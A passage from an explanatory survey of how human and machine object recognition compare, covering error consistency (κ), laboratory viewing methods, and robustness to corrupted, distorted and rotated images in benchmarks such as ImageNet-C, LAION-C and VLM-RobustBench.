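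Tavella and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on surface features such as texture and material. The results are compatible with that, but the experiment can't establish it because the two sets don't contain the same objects. Only the hammer, the screwdriver and the adjustable wrench appear in both. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts or bolts, while the real tools include none. A small black nut seen from directly above may be hard to name whatever it is made of. Each set also has only ten objects, and scores varied widely between them. For Qwen 2.5 VL on the real tools, the standard deviation was 1.83, which is larger than the average score. On a different measure of matching words, three of the eight models did slightly better on the printed objects, and a fourth, the smallest, did clearly better.

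All eight models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026. A more convincing test would be to print a copy of every real tool, photograph both from the same angle, and then paint the copies to look like metal and wood. If the models failed to recognize the green hammer but recognized it once it was painted, its surface would be the cause of the failure.

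## How human and machine errors are compared

Two observers can be equally accurate and still get different images wrong. Suppose a person and a network each name the animal correctly in 70 out of 100 photographs, but the person misses animals almost hidden by fog or bushes, while the network misses animals on unfamiliar backgrounds. They clearly recognise animals in different ways, and nobody could predict from the scores alone which photographs the network would get wrong next.

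### Error consistency

Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a way to measure this difference in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2020 paper unrelated to the later study of multiplication with the same short title. They adapted a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between people. *Error consistency*, written κ, shows how far two observers make mistakes on the same images, beyond what chance predicts:

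κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. The observed agreement is the share of images on which they agree. The expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their mistakes were independent. For observers with accuracies p and q, that is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

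If each observer is right 70% of the time, chance alone makes both right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of images and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the expected agreement is 58%. Suppose they actually agree on 70% of images. Then

κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42 ≈ 0.29

If two observers each get 30 of 100 images wrong, and they are both right or both wrong on 70 images, they share 15 errors, compared with the 9 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they shared all 30 errors and −0.43 if they shared none.

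Without the correction for chance, almost any two accurate observers would seem to make similar errors. Two observers who are each right on 95% of images agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never get the same image wrong.

κ is harder to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a person is right on 70% of images and a model on 95%. Even if the person also misses every image that the model misses, κ cannot exceed 0.22, because the model is right on 25 images out of 100 that the person gets wrong.

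A κ near zero is good evidence that two observers use different methods, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they use the same one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out that two sorting programs can work differently and still always produce the same list. Also, some images are hard for anyone, so two unrelated methods may both fail on them.

### The laboratory method

Much of the evidence comes from a vision laboratory in Tübingen, Germany. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The participant sits in a dark room with their chin on a rest. A small square appears at the centre of a screen for 300 milliseconds, then an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise for another 200. The participant has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, such as a dog, a chair or a bottle, and has to guess if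 unsure. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. A session of 1,280 images takes 47 minutes, and only a few people take part in each experiment.

A network has to choose from the same 16 categories. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a program adds the network's probabilities for all the breeds to get a probability for "dog". The category with the highest total is the network's answer.

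The patch of noise, which psychologists call a *mask*, makes the comparison fairer. A standard image network works in a single pass from pixels to answer, whereas the brain also has many connections that run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. The short display and the mask reduce the influence of these connections as far as an experiment can. But they also limit people to a single glance. With more time, people can move their eyes around the image and think about it, so a model that is more accurate than people at 200 milliseconds may still be less accurate than people who can look for longer.

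The choice of images, like the timing, affects the comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small reduction lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points on average but machine accuracy by only 14, and Ullman's group concluded that people rely on features that the machines lack. When other researchers cropped images according to a network's failures instead, the network's accuracy fell fairly sharply at the last step, while human accuracy hardly fell. Part of the original difference therefore came from using human failures to choose the images.

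### From a wide human lead to a narrow one

Geirhos and colleagues (2018) compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve kinds of altered image, using 82,880 human trials. The networks did about as well as people on greyscale and colour-reversed images, and slightly worse at low contrast. People outperformed the networks by more on images that were noisy, blurred, warped, or rotated by 90 degrees or more.

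Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of noise in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, an earlier version of that work. They took faded grey photographs and shifted each pixel's brightness by a random amount, up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Human accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. The accuracy of the network VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, and that of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, from 70.0% to 19.3%. With much stronger noise, AlexNet and another of the networks answered "bottle" for almost every image, while people still spread their guesses over the categories.

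In the first κ results, for pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. *Beyond Accuracy* also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, including its feedback connections. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so imitating part of the brain's wiring had apparently not made its errors more human.

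By 2021 the gap in accuracy had mostly closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports another 85,120 trials from 90 people and tests of 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The table shows five of those models, with the human averages that Wolff and colleagues report for the same test. Noisy Student is a convolutional network trained partly on 300 million photographs labelled by another network.

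| Observer | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72% | 0.43 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |

Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet and much more accurate than people, but its errors matched human errors no better than AlexNet's did. CLIP's errors matched more closely, but its κ was still far below the human figure. Models have since become more accurate than people on some newer kinds of distortion too.

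The overall averages combine two different patterns. On five of the 17 sets (sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, blurred images, and images with conflicting shape and texture), people were still more accurate than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, the best models had passed human accuracy, and further gains in accuracy did not increase κ. The formula for κ may partly explain this, because once a model is more accurate than people, each additional image that it gets right and people get wrong counts as another disagreement.

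Networks agreed with one another far more than with people, even when their designs were quite different. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same images, but only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on repainted images. This supports the idea that training data shapes a network's errors more than its design does. On silhouettes, however, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, so the evidence is mixed.

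### How long people need to look

In the 2021 results, the best models matched people who had 200 milliseconds to look. But in 2023, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues wrote in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* that people still outperform object recognisers. They argue that progress towards human-level recognition is difficult to judge because nobody has measured how hard the test images are.

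Researchers measured the *minimum viewing time*, the shortest display that people need to recognise the object in an image. The Decoder reports that they used displays lasting from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. The images came from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a collection designed to be less biased than ordinary photographs. Many images in current collections show the object so clearly that both people and machines recognise it easily.

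A high score on a test made up mostly of easy images can hide a serious weakness. If there are nine easy images for every hard one, a model that recognises all the easy ones and none of the hard ones will score 90%.

Viewing time also affects κ. An image that takes people two seconds to recognise usually counts as a human error in a 200-millisecond test. If a model also gets it wrong, κ goes up, even though a person with more time would have got it right.

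### Ranking distortions by human difficulty

Researchers usually describe a distortion by its setting, such as a blur of 5 pixels or a contrast of 10%, but it is not obvious which of these is more severe. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, ranked distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. They reanalysed the 2021 human trials, using 14 of the 17 sets, and tested 31 models.

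They first convert each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), because accuracies on clear images bunch up just below 100% and this spreads them out. A distortion's score is then

Δ = (average for distorted images − average for clear images) / standard deviation for clear images

On clear images, the average converted value was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people get 60% right at some level of blur, the converted value is 0.41 and the score is (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28 ≈ −6.2. Any level of noise or fading at which people also get 60% right has the same score.

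Human scores fell into four groups: about the same as on clear images (*reference*), moderately worse (*near*), much worse (*far*), and no better than guessing (*extreme*). Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of the comparison with models because guesses contain no pattern for a model to match. Earlier studies that averaged over every level of distortion may have included some of these guesses, though Geirhos and colleagues had already dropped the levels at which people scored below 20%.

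For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged κ with a second measure, the rate at which two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. They then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. In the near group, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. In the far group, the order reversed, and the κ of the convolutional networks fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. CLIP models and BLIP, another model trained on images with text, ranked high in both groups. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

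Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves both texture and shape partly visible, so a network that relies on texture can still agree with people, but severe distortion removes the fine detail it needs. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The CLIP models learned from far more images than the convolutional networks, so CLIP's better ranking may come from the data. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a ranking from mildly distorted images may not hold for severely distorted ones.

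People's errors also differed between the groups. In the near group, people tended to miss the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, as if something in the picture had misled them. In the far group, their mistakes varied more from person to person.

κ cannot detect false leads, because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one is "bear" and the other "boat". Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, went back to the 2018 trials to see which categories people and networks mistook for which. They looked for one-way confusions, such as calling cats "dog" more often than dogs "cat". People had some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, but it averaged only 4 percentage points. Networks had one in 54% of pairs, averaging 14 points, because they tended to put many different objects into a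 few favourite categories. The older networks had this habit even though their accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's.

### Blurring the model's images

Wolff and colleagues found that the blurring that raised a large CLIP model's shape bias also made its errors more like people's. Blurring is a form of *low-pass filtering*, which removes fine detail and keeps the broad pattern of light and dark. The human answers used for comparison came from the original, unblurred images.

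With a blur of 2.5 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, the model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Stronger blur lowered κ again. Accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Most of the other models tested also became more consistent with people as blur increased, up to some level.

The image generator Imagen had held the record for κ, at 0.31, and other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made its vision more human. Wolff and colleagues began their experiment to test this explanation. Imagen also shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the CLIP model's images to that size, its κ reached 0.35, so learning to generate images isn't necessary for human-like errors.

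Wolff and colleagues think blurring helps because it gives the model roughly the information a person gets from a glance. The eye's optics lose some fine detail, and when an image is shown for 200 milliseconds, people are also less sensitive to what remains. Psychologists have measured this sensitivity by finding how faint a pattern of stripes can be before people stop seeing it. A filter based on those measurements raised κ to 0.365, almost as high as the best blur did. This is good evidence for the explanation because the measurements came from separate experiments, whereas Wolff and colleagues found the best blur by trying different strengths on the test images.

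The blurred model's accuracy matched the human average of 72%, which may explain some of the gain, because κ can go higher when two observers are equally accurate. If the glance explanation is right, a model should need less blur to match people who have longer to look. Wolff and colleagues didn't test this. They argue that people with more time would make too few errors for a reliable κ, and that many of those errors would come from random lapses of attention.

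### Whether machines should make human mistakes

Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a system more predictable and therefore easier to trust. A driver who can barely see through fog will expect a camera to perform poorly too, but has no reason to expect it to miss a cyclist on a clear day. They also point out that human accuracy declines gradually across many kinds of distortion, while a model may do very well on one and fail on another. A model that shares human errors may share this stability. Both arguments are reasonable, but the study didn't test whether people can predict such a model's mistakes, or whether they trust it more.

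The argument for putting accuracy first is that a model may have to give up correct answers to match people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model could reach a κ of at most 0.674 with the people in the 2021 trials, and only by being wrong on a third of the images. As accuracy approaches 100%, κ has to approach zero. They expect any machine that is more accurate than people to use features that people don't. Blurring discards some of those features, which is why it lowered the CLIP model's accuracy by 6 points.

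Different errors can also be useful when a person and a machine work together. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 9% of images. With a κ of 0.29, both are wrong on 15%. With a κ of 1, both are wrong on 30%, and the machine is no use for catching the person's mistakes. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) found that networks beat people on hard images from a collection of tiny photographs but did worse on easy ones, and suggested combining their strengths. However, when the person and the machine disagree, somebody still has to work out which is right.

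Whether a model should make human-like errors depends on what it is for. Psychologists who want a model of human vision need it to make the errors humans make, so they would consider Noisy Student's 83% accuracy partly a failure. For a car's camera, blurring the input to raise error consistency (κ) would make no sense if it meant missing more pedestrians. If two cameras miss equally many pedestrians, the one with more human-like errors might be easier for a driver to supervise, but the driver would also be less likely to notice the pedestrians it missed.

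## Recognition in degraded and distorted images

A *corruption* is a non-malicious degradation of an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Corruptions are among the easiest distribution shifts to study, because a short program can add fog to thousands of labelled photographs and the labels stay correct.

### What corruption does to an image

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Many filters in the first layers of a convolutional network measure differences between neighbouring values. Suppose a row of six pixels crosses from a dark dog to a pale wall, with values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the one on its right gives 0, 0, 150, 0, 0, where the only nonzero value marks the dog's edge.

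Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200, and a filter detects edges by subtracting each pixel from the one to its right. The filter gives 0, 0, 150, 0, 0. Averaging over three pixels changes the row to 50, 50, 100, 150, 200, 200, and the filter then gives 0, 50, 50, 50, 0. The edge is now a third as strong and spread over three places. Blur weakens the texture of a dog's fur more than the dog's outline, because averaging nearly removes the contrast between light and dark hairs that are only a pixel or two apart.

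Fog mixes the brightness of every pixel with its own. With an equal mix and a fog brightness of 200, a row of pixels with values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200 becomes 125, 125, 125, 200, 200, 200. The edge stays in the same place, but the difference in brightness across it falls by half, from 150 to 75.

Noise adds a random amount to each pixel. If these amounts are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 levels, the noise in the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28. An edge filter that compares neighbouring pixels then responds everywhere, and a faint real edge of 20 levels is lost among the false ones.

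JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. Heavy compression therefore removes faint texture and creates false edges between blocks. Resampling changes the number of pixels, merging them to shrink the image or calculating new ones between them to enlarge it.

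These changes carry through to the later layers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on CLIP models, which found that the lists of numbers these models compute for images become more alike as corruption gets worse, both within and between categories. The numbers for the captions don't change, so a photo of a dog in fog may end up about as close to "a photo of a kettle" as to "a photo of a dog".

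### ImageNet-C and corruption error

For several years the standard test was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by corrupting ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the particle nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
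| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 types of corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions, because a model trained on them would seem more robust than it was. They supplied four other types, including mud or rain spattered on the lens, for testing a method during development.

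Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compared each model with AlexNet. A model's *corruption error* for one type of corruption is

CE = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

Suppose a model misclassifies 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of images at five increasing levels of fog, and AlexNet misclassifies 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95%. The model's corruption error is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 200/420, or about 48%. The model makes fewer than half as many errors as AlexNet but still misclassifies 40% of the foggy images.

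The average over all 15 types is the *mean corruption error*. It is 100% for AlexNet by definition and was 76.7% for ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 was also better on clean images, with 23.9% error to AlexNet's 43.5%. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error before dividing. If the model in the fog example gets 10% of clean images wrong, fog adds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points of error, or 150 in all. Taking AlexNet's clean error as 43.5%, fog adds 202.5 points to its total. The model's *relative* corruption error for fog is 150/202.5, or 74%.

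ResNet-50 averaged 105.0% on this relative measure, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two. The measure slightly disadvantages more accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose. ResNet-50 started at 76.1% and AlexNet at 56.5%. Some larger networks still did better, such as ResNeXt-101, which had a relative corruption error of 80.1%.

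Progress was also uneven. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for changes in brightness but 89% for frosted glass.

A companion test, ImageNet-P, used sequences of frames that each differed only slightly from the one before. When the picture gradually changed size, a small ResNet gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Why ImageNet-C aged

Many of these corruptions were new to a network trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that they are not new to models trained on web images. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images and captions used to train many CLIP models, for the names of the corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures much like those in ImageNet-C.

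CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-C may come partly from seeing similar corruptions in its web training data. The scores still suggest that CLIP can handle familiar corruptions such as blur, but they are weak evidence about corruptions absent from that data. Other test sets overlap with web data in the same way. Recent models also score so similarly on ImageNet-C that the benchmark hardly distinguishes them.

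### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that were meant to be too strange to appear often even on the web:

- *Mosaic* replaces each small tile of the photograph with a miniature picture of a similar average colour.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour layers out of line.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the image as short, slightly bent strokes.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
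- *Stickers* covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 images.

To check that these images were less familiar than those in ImageNet-C, they measured how far each test set was from LAION. A CLIP model turned every image into a list of numbers. For each collection, they calculated the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The Fréchet distance between two collections is

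d = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

which is zero when the averages and the variation are the same. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Both test sets are made from ImageNet photographs, so most of the difference probably comes from the distortions. However, no particular distance marks the point at which an image becomes out-of-distribution.

Most of the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the category, so lost information alone does not explain why they are hard to recognize. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a large CLIP vision transformer on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical lines.

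The strongest Stickers images may be an exception. In a separate breakdown by intensity, which doesn't quite match the averages above, the fine-tuned model scored only 14.3% on them, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The fine-tuned model's accuracy also shows only that some usable information survives, which could be the background colour rather than any part of the object.

Li and colleagues compared 58 image models and the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 students, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier Tübingen experiments, and earned a bonus for high scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. The two EVA models are vision transformers that were trained to fill in hidden parts of images before they were trained on labels.

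| Observer | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| EVA, giant | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02, large | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
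| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

In 2018, people clearly outperformed networks on most strong distortions. On the LAION-C benchmark, the best models matched or beat the best people, but ResNet-50 was far behind, even with a modern training recipe. The models' errors did not become more humanlike as their accuracy rose, and their error consistency with people never exceeded about 0.45.

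### What a contest between the best can show

The models' lead depends on the choice of distortions. On the first three in the table, the best people averaged 64.0% and the giant EVA model 57.7%. On the last three, the people averaged 46.5% and the model 77.2%. Without the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover things up, Li and colleagues would have reported that people were still slightly ahead.

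The "best person" row also combines different people, the top scorers from groups of about six, because each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each. With 300 images, a score of 58% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the highest of several such scores tends to be a lucky one. The models' scores have much less error because most models saw every image. This luck favors people, while comparing the best of 58 models with the best of only about six people favors the models. Neither effect is large enough to explain a gap of 40 points on Geometric shapes.

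Li and colleagues think that the models probably got those answers from what was left of the background. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest. The EVA models had been trained on ImageNet, so unlike the students, they had learned what usually surrounds a boat or a snake in ImageNet photographs. Naming a hidden fish from a strip of water counts as a correct answer, but the same shortcut fails when the fish is on a plate. EVA's earlier training in filling in hidden patches may also have made the covered images more familiar than intended.

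The two vision-language models often made the opposite mistake of describing the stickers. In one Mosaic image of a fruit, GPT-4o identified many of the miniature pictures as butterflies and answered "butterfly".

LAION-C uses artificial distortions to stand in for conditions that nobody has anticipated. This is reasonable if models that cope with one unfamiliar condition tend to cope with others, but the table gives mixed support for that. The giant EVA model was the best of those shown on Stickers but did worse than the average person on Mosaic. LAION-C is good evidence that the best models can handle some images unlike anything they trained on, but it provides little evidence of how well they would recognise a pedestrian through a cracked lens.

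### When a mild change does more harm than a severe one

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three levels of severity and seven at a single level, for a total of 133 settings. The main results are averages over the nine models that answered without reasoning first.

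The models answered multiple-choice questions instead of naming objects. MMBench supplied 869 questions that mostly require looking at the picture, and MMMU-Pro supplied 532 exam-style questions. Saxena and colleagues also removed the pictures to find out how much they mattered. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so corrupting the pictures can lower accuracy much less on MMMU-Pro.

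These are the average losses on MMBench, in percentage points, for the three Qwen models:

| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging by interpolation | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Darkening | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaged over all nine models, mild glass blur that many people would barely notice lowered scores by 8.1 points, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by only 1.6. The figure for darkening is hard to reconcile with the 4.0-point drop for the Qwen models. The largest drops came from enlarging the image six times, which lowered every model's score by between 26 and 34 points.

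Darkening a picture until it looks nearly black to a person does little harm to a network's recognition, because the network receives the pixels as numbers and their ratios barely change. Suppose a row of pixels crosses the edge between a dog and a brighter wall, with values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200. Darkening the row to a tenth gives 5, 5, 5, 20, 20, 20. The wall is still four times as bright as the dog, and a later layer can undo the change by multiplying by ten. Rounding erases only the faintest differences.

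Glass blur moves pixels around, which is harder to undo. A common way to imitate frosted glass is to swap nearby pixels at random and then blur the result, so straight edges become ragged. In *VLM-RobustBench* the severity setting controls the blur, which might explain why the mildest setting did the most harm, since a stronger blur could smooth the ragged edges. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that vision transformers are vulnerable because scrambling a patch makes it unlike any they have learned. Patches can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50, which doesn't use them, also improved less over AlexNet on frosted glass than on any other corruption.

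The 30-point loss on enlarged images is puzzling. Saxena and colleagues blame flaws introduced by interpolation, but smooth enlargement adds pixels without discarding any, and people would see much the same picture. The loss would be easier to understand if a later step cropped the enlarged image or shrank it badly. The fault would then be in the software around the model, but users would still need to know about it.

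Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions did on average. Reversing left and right lowered them by 6.9 points, and inverting the colours by 10.1. These figures probably exaggerate the models' weakness, because the alterations may change the right answer to some questions, such as which of two people is on the left or what colour a car is. Saxena and colleagues report no check for this. When the right answer changes, the alteration is not covariate shift, and a model that answers correctly about the altered image is marked wrong.

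They conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is clearly true across types of corruption, but within one type severity usually does matter. On MMBench, the average rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71, where 1 would mean that every increase in severity increased the loss. It was only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, but the losses there were mostly small and one question is worth 0.2 points, so chance could easily reverse their order. Chance may also explain a result in *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), in which one model's accuracy on questions about photographs rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure got stronger, since overexposure is unlikely to have helped.

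### Extra reasoning time

Many vision-language models can now write out their reasoning before they answer. Saxena and colleagues compared two Qwen models with versions trained to do this. On clean MMMU-Pro questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model from 35.2% to 50.0%. Averaged over all 133 settings, the reasoning version lost only 3.8 points and stayed well ahead of the ordinary one. But under the alteration that hurt each version most, the reasoning version fell to 26.9% and the ordinary one to 26.2%, not far above the 23.8% that the ordinary version scored without any image.

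Reasoning therefore helped with most damaged images, but almost all of its advantage disappeared when the damage was severe enough. We would expect this if the model reasons from what its image encoder passes on, because reasoning cannot restore a detail that the encoder has lost. On MMBench, where the questions depend more on looking, reasoning hardly changed either the clean score or the worst loss.

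*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether 18 models could identify the type and severity of distortion in an image by choosing from four options, such as "Gaussian blur, moderate". Reasoning lowered accuracy in four of the five models tested both with and without it. The true effect may be worse, because the scores exclude some reasoning runs that reached their text limit before giving an answer.

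The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right without reasoning. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of the questions, and 65.7% by majority vote. GPT-5.4 got 51.6% overall, with 38.4% at the mildest severity and 72.9% at the strongest. It would therefore judge slight damage poorly, and *VLM-RobustBench* found that such damage sometimes matters. But the task doesn't require the model to recognise objects, so a low score doesn't mean that the distortion would make it misidentify them.

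### The leading models of 2026

A search in December 2026 found no published test of how well GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 recognize objects in corrupted images. Tests of slightly earlier models mostly use questions that require more than naming an object.

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports results for models that handle text, images and sound. As visual noise increased over four levels, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 78.7% to 67.8%, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's fell only from 73.6% to 70.4%. Gemini scored higher than Qwen with light noise but lower with heavy noise, so a ranking based on nearly clean images would have been misleading about performance on very noisy ones.

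The effect of corruption also depends on what it hides. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) had models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe scientific figures with some parts blurred. The top models lost about 8 to 10 points when the blurred parts could not be worked out from the rest of the figure, but only 1 to 3 when they could. A high score on a blurred image may therefore reflect good guessing from context.

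*BRUCE* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on corrupted science questions. It reports that Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions before any corruption, and attributes this to the difficulty of the questions. But guessing would normally get some of them right, so a fault in how the test read the model's answers is more likely.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to connect GLM-5.3, a large language model that could not process images, to an existing image encoder. The combined model scored 62.9% on the MMMU-Pro benchmark with the images and 41.9% without them. Moderate noise and moderate changes in brightness or colour did not clearly lower its score. Making the images twelve times brighter lowered the score by 17.5 points, and extreme noise lowered it by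 21.4, about as much as the images had added.

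## Recognition from unusual angles and in unusual places

Turning an object moves its parts in the image, hides some of them and brings others into view, whereas fog, blur and noise change the brightness of the pixels but leave the parts roughly where they were. A frying pan 30 centimetres across and 5 deep looks like a disc from above, but from the side it looks like a strip six times as long as it is tall, with a handle sticking out of one end.

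### Turning the picture and turning the object

Anyone can turn a printed photograph on a table, and a program can do the same to a digital one. If the picture turns by an angle θ about its centre, a point at position (x, y) moves to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

When a program rotates a picture by a given angle, each point's new position depends only on its old one, so the program can compute the rotated picture from the original. Programmers often rotate training photographs this way so that a network learns to recognise tilted objects.

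Rotation *in depth* turns the object itself so that another side faces the camera. Suppose a chair turns by an angle θ about a vertical line through its centre, far enough from the camera for perspective not to matter. A point that is x to the right of the centre and z in front of it moves to a horizontal position of

x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

A photograph does not record depth. Suppose the chair faces the camera, with one front leg 20 centimetres to the right of the centre and 20 centimetres in front of it. The back leg is directly behind the front leg, 20 centimetres beyond the centre, so it is hidden. When the chair turns by 30 degrees, the front leg moves to 27.3 centimetres to the right of the centre and the back leg to 7.3, so the two legs now appear 20 centimetres apart. A program that has only the first photograph cannot draw the back leg, because the photograph shows neither its position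 nor its appearance.

### Computer-drawn objects in random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D computer models, which can be drawn from any angle, of 30 objects found on or near roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They drew the objects on a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, correctly named the object in 83.2% of a set of ordinary views. When the researchers chose each object's rotation, position and distance at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object.

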